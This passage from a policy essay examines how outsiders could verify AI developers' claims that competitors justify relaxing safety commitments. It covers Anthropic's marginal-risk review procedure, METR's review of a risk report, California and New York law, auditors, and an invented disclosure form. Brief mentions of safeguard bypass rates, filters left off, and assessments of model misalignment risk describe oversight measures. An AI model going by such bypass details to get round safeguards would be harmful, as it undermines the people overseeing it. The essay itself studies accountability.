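| How safely they do it | Safety reports, and outsiders' attempts to get past safeguards | Internal monitoring and incidents | Failures nobody has noticed |
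| What the company's own act adds | Price and availability of its model | Usage records and the misuse it has blocked | Which model attackers would otherwise have chosen |
| What alternatives it tried | Lobbying and public offers | Private offers to rivals, and estimates of what waiting would cost | Whether rivals would have accepted an offer nobody made |
| Whether the reason came first | Dates of policies and launches | Drafts, board papers and launch schedules | Executives' motives, which they may not see clearly themselves |

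Unreleased models can make public comparisons misleading. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says this model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On a more general index, the gap was about a month of normal progress. A rival judging Anthropic by its released models would therefore have misjudged its general ability slightly and its research ability much more.

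A company can also be mistaken about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. For almost a year, about 50,000 people working for contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological filters, because their traffic carried a label meant for internal use. During that time, Anthropic could have claimed in good faith that its filters covered everyone they were supposed to cover, and an auditor who read only its policies would have agreed.

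The order of events is easier to prove than motives. An auditor with access to dated drafts and launch schedules could see whether a risk analysis existed when the company fixed its release date. If John Gardner was right that a justification must be a reason the company acted on, even a correct analysis cannot justify the decision if it was written afterward. Outsiders can also ask whether the company has ever run the same kind of analysis and decided to wait. If it has always gone ahead, the analysis may not be influencing the decision.

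### Anthropic's procedure for marginal risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a special procedure for arguments about marginal risk. It applies if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the low marginal risk of its own models. The company's next Risk Report must then include four extra analyses:

- what it knows about how its current and future models, and its safeguards, compare with those of relevant competitors;
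- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

These analyses cover rivals fairly well but alternatives only in part. Anthropic has to describe its advocacy, but not the less risky options it considered, such as a release to a few organizations. It does not have to say when it decided to go ahead or estimate how much dangerous use of a rival's model its own model would displace, although the result of the risk calculation can depend on that estimate.

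Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and its staff criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve it and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a real safeguard because it takes the final decision away from the executives who run the business.

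The safeguard depends on how the company classifies its own reasoning. The company must produce the four analyses when its decision rests "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the extra approval only when marginal risk plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who would otherwise share the final decision, also makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. GovAI noticed a related problem in the old escape clause, which gave Anthropic an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. The new procedure adds an incentive to say that marginal risk played only a minor role in the decision, or that industry-wide risk is not yet high.

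The policy also leaves unclear whether a model could go into use before the board and the Trust had approved the argument for it. They approve the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months instead of with each release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the extra approval requirement applies to the Risk Report.

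Anthropic must obtain an external review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one past Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and a significantly redacted report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. Relying on marginal risk does not trigger a review. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any report. The table shows how the two procedures combine.

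| Situation | Board and Trust must approve | External review |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk plays a major role, no model is past the threshold | Yes | Only if the Trust asks |
| Marginal risk plays a major role, a model is past the threshold, little is redacted | Yes | Only if the Trust asks |
| Marginal risk plays a major role, a model is past the threshold, much is redacted | Yes | Required |
| Marginal risk plays no role, a model is past the threshold, much is redacted | No | Required |

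Suppose Anthropic concluded that the industry's AI models had made biological attacks much more likely, and released a new model anyway because its rivals' models were just as dangerous. If none of Anthropic's models had passed the research threshold, no outsider would have to examine that argument.

Anthropic's rule makes some sense, because a reviewer who sees the important parts of a report can judge it when readers without them can't. But readers may be unable to check a comparison with rivals even when Anthropic redacts nothing, because the evidence is inside other companies. Such comparisons therefore need outside review at least as much as redacted pages do.

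When a review takes place, the reviewers must be experts in dangerous capabilities and in how tests for them can mislead. Neither they nor anyone above them in their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. They see nearly everything, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so the board and the Trust could approve it before hearing from them. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the review before the report is approved.

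### The first Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic does not appear to have needed the marginal-risk procedure in either of its two Risk Reports so far, though it discussed both absolute and marginal risk in each. The procedure starts when Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high, and in February it rated all four of its priority risks as low or very low. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic rated the risks from misaligned models and from biological weapons as low in the August report. Outside reviewers have therefore not yet had to judge a decision that Anthropic justified by its rivals' conduct.

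Outside reviewers have judged a simpler claim, and their findings suggest how hard it would be to check a claim that competitive pressure justified a departure. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The most reassuring answer available was that this was less than 50 percent likely, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

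Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them before reporting the result. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model did not meet the threshold, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also warned that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result.

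METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence appeared only after the model's release, so a reviewer who had to decide beforehand could not have used it.

METR began its review on March 6 but did not publish the original and updated versions until May 8 (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had given selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the reviews covered. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it let METR disclose that a review was under way and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

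Anthropic did not have to invite this review, because it had not classified the model as highly capable. The year before, it had similarly shown METR the redacted passages of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. To its credit, the company has so far accepted more outside scrutiny than its policy requires. But a company under pressure may abandon voluntary reviews that it accepted when the risks were low.

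When the August report appeared, the Trust had not used its power to request a review, and Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time. METR later reviewed the report's section on automated research. According to its contents list, the report also includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude raised at least one concern that Mowshowitz shared, but it is not an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and sells it.

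Reviewers also need to check whether definitions have changed. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help the attackers it worries about, but found that they did not meet its threshold for new biological weapons. Significant help had been part of the test until Anthropic redefined that threshold in May. An outsider who compared only the conclusions of the reports from before and after the change would have missed it.

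The next report, due by about February 2027, could be the first to require an external review. The review will be compulsory if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers past the threshold for automated research and its public version omits important information. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold.

### OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment

Outsiders' main protection under OpenAI's exception for rivals is the company's promise to publicly acknowledge any adjustment to its requirements. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this among the steps OpenAI would take "first", before making the adjustment. This timing is better than Anthropic's because critics would hear about the change in time to object. Anthropic has to explain more, but its explanation may come in a report published after the decision.

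OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, on the advice of a group of internal safety leaders. The company has not promised outside approval or review of the adjustment. What it has promised about adjustments applies only when it admits to using the exception. A company that reads a requirement narrowly, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, has no adjustment to acknowledge. Outsiders therefore have to check which safeguards the company uses, as well as whether it has announced a change.

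### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and Gallagher points out that the maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions.

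The law is stricter than Anthropic's current policy about comparisons with rivals. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these companies build. So a developer cannot exempt a risk from the law by showing that a rival's chatbot would give the same answer. Anthropic's 2023 footnote used the same baseline.

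But the companies choose which document the law applies to. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The duty to justify a material change therefore does not obviously cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than that policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies, objected that the framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

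OpenAI has also split its commitments between two documents. Its exception for competitive pressure is in the Preparedness Framework, but it names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, and that document has no such exception. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, whatever its competitors have released. OpenAI would still have to meet this standard if it used the exception to weaken a safeguard, so its legal duties may be firmer than its voluntary ones on this point. However, OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

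The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to follow a framework, because it covers what a company says about catastrophic risk in any document. If a company claimed that a rival was two months behind when its own staff had estimated ten months, it might break the law even if the claim appeared in a voluntary report. A prosecutor would have to obtain the staff estimate and show that the claim was unreasonable or not made in good faith.

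New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law requires an outsider to check a company's reasoning before a release.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further for the companies that signed it. They send regulators a report on each of their most advanced models, and they generally have to let independent evaluators test the model. A company can skip some of this work, including the outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model must itself carry acceptable risk, and the company must know it well enough to compare the two, which in practice usually means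 an earlier model of its own. This exception saves a company from repeating work it has already done. A careless rival's model would not qualify as a reference, so the exception does not support the replacement argument, in which a company excuses its own danger by pointing to someone else's.

In its justification for each model, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This is useful for checking a departure because the company commits to a test before it has a reason to choose a convenient one. However, the public may not see the record, because OpenAI promises to document it but not to publish it in full. The Code covers only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

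The federal arrangements are voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August the leading companies agreed at the White House to a framework that lets the government review their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rules are private. Officials who test models from several companies are well placed to check a company's claim about its rivals, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has asked them to do so.

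The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies signed in September, adds outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31 and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start before they have a common standard to audit against. After the Accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled better. An auditor who checks only internal controls would have no reason to test that claim.

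A court could obtain evidence that the companies have not promised to show any auditor. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models, and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger. If the case gets far enough, the judge could order the defendants to hand over emails and board papers, which would show when the companies formed their reasons. The suit could also make companies less candid, because admitting significant absolute risk in a Risk Report helps the people suing them.

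### Auditors who can see several companies

Most of these checks cover one company at a time, but a claim about rivals concerns at least two. An auditor with access to several developers could ask each for its unreleased test results and launch plans. A company wanting to depart from a commitment would state its claim precisely, for example that a rival will release a comparable model within six months. The auditor would then report only whether the evidence supported the claim.

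An auditor can help the public check the justification without revealing either company's test scores. In the worked example on risk, suppose the company's model would displace three quarters of the rival's use. Releasing the model lowers the total risk from 2.4 to 1.8 percent if the rival is four months behind, but raises it from 1.2 to 1.5 percent if the rival is eight months behind. The auditor could tell the public which case applies by saying only whether the rival will arrive within six months.

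The auditor would still have to take the displacement figure largely on trust, because nobody can observe which model an attacker would have chosen. Developers in China, who make the strongest open-weight models, might refuse the auditor access. Even a short answer can speed up a race, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. One remedy would be to give the answer to a regulator first and publish it only if the company goes ahead. Exchanging information only with an auditor would also reduce the antitrust problem, since the companies would not be sharing their plans with each other.

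No auditor has this kind of access yet. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is starting to build ways to verify companies' claims. Amodei has promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic like that of employees, which would help them check the dates and alternatives at that one company. But Gallagher warns that auditing does little good if the standards are weak. She thinks Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to satisfy and would probably pass an audit against it.

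Gallagher proposes borrowing from financial auditing, in which an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have suggested a version for AI in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. The policy analyst Dean Ball is more cautious, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write the technical details. These concerns have little force against a standard for claims about rivals, because it would mostly require a named competitor, a date and the evidence, and those requirements would not become outdated with each new model.

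### Trackers and employees

Trackers need no permission from the companies. The Midas Project's Watchtower compares what companies promise with what they do, and can catch discrepancies quickly. The group kept watching after Google said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the updated Deep Think mode. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. A tracker can also keep old versions of a policy, so that a company cannot change a definition unnoticed. But a tracker depends on public evidence, so it would not have found Anthropic's internal model or the missing biological filters before the company disclosed them.

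Employees can see much of what trackers miss. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and updates its board on the reports every quarter. According to its change log, the company published an updated policy in March 2026 that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. California's law also protects employees who work on assessing or managing catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

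Whistleblower protections work best when there is a breach to report. A company may follow every step of its procedure and still rely on a weak argument about rivals, in which case an employee who disagrees has no violation to report. Many employees also own shares and may gain from a release. In July Anthropic narrowed the group that sees its full reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some information had become too sensitive. This is reasonable for security, but fewer people can now notice when the public version omits an important fact. A company could make up for this by recording how many of those readers disagreed with the decision and publishing their reasons anonymously.

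### End conditions and expiry dates

A company that departs from a commitment because of a rival should say in advance what would end the exception. For example, the exception could end if the rival withdraws its model, adds proper safeguards, or fails to release the model that the company predicted.

An end condition fails if nobody notices that it has been met, so an exception also needs an expiry date. If a company says a rival will catch up within four months, its permission to act on that forecast should lapse after four months unless the rival has caught up. To renew it, the company would have to make its case again with newer evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas under an open-ended exception its critics have to show that circumstances have changed.

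Expiry dates have two weaknesses. A company may renew an exception routinely, so someone other than its executives should approve at least the second renewal. Some departures also cannot be reversed when the exception expires. A company can restore a filter or withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If an exception permits an irreversible act, the evidence for it should be checked before the company acts.

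### A form for claiming the exception

A company could put all this on one page and publish it before it acts. In the invented case below, a company called Calder has promised to test its safeguards for eight weeks before releasing a model with expert hacking skills. It started testing on March 16 and wants to release the model on April 6, five weeks early, because a rival called Orrin has released a similar one.

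| Question | Calder's answer | What an outside check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment are you departing from, and how? | Eight weeks of outside testing before release. We will release after three. | A tracker can compare this with the policy, but not with private assurances to staff. |
| Which rival is the reason, and what has it done? | Orrin released a comparable model on March 2. Outside testers got past its safeguards half the time. | Government testers can repeat the tests, but may not know what monitoring Orrin does behind the scenes. |
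| How much risk does your act add? | Our model has a 0.05 percent chance of leading to a severe attack in the five weeks. Orrin's would have served 20 to 80 percent of those attackers anyway, so we add 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points. | An auditor can check the arithmetic, but not which model attackers would have chosen. |
| What alternatives did you try? | On March 5 we proposed a joint eight-week test to Orrin, which did not reply. We rejected a release to 40 security firms because other customers would leave. | An auditor can read the letter, but cannot know whether a better offer would have worked. |
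| When did you decide, and when did you write this analysis? | We booked the launch on March 4 and finished the first draft of the analysis on March 16. | Records show dates, but not conversations that nobody wrote down. |
| Who approved it, and who disagreed? | The board, by five votes to two. Eleven employees objected, and their reasons are attached. | Employees who feared for their jobs may have said nothing. |
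| Which safeguards remain? | All filters and monitoring stay on. | Reviewers may not notice a filter that someone has switched off by mistake. |
| What ends the exception? | It expires on May 11, or earlier if Orrin adds comparable safeguards. We will then withdraw the model unless it has passed all eight weeks of testing. | The expiry date does nothing about attacks in the meantime. |

Calder's risk estimate looks small, but two of its other answers should worry a reader. It rejected the limited release for a commercial reason, although that release would have helped defenders while the tests continued. It also set its launch date two days after Orrin's release, 12 days before it had a draft of the analysis meant to justify the launch. Once the form is public, an outsider can see both problems without any secret information.

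Calder could lie about the dates. If California's law applied to it, a false answer could count as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the attorney general would have to discover the lie, and the maximum penalty might be less than Calder earned from five extra weeks of sales.
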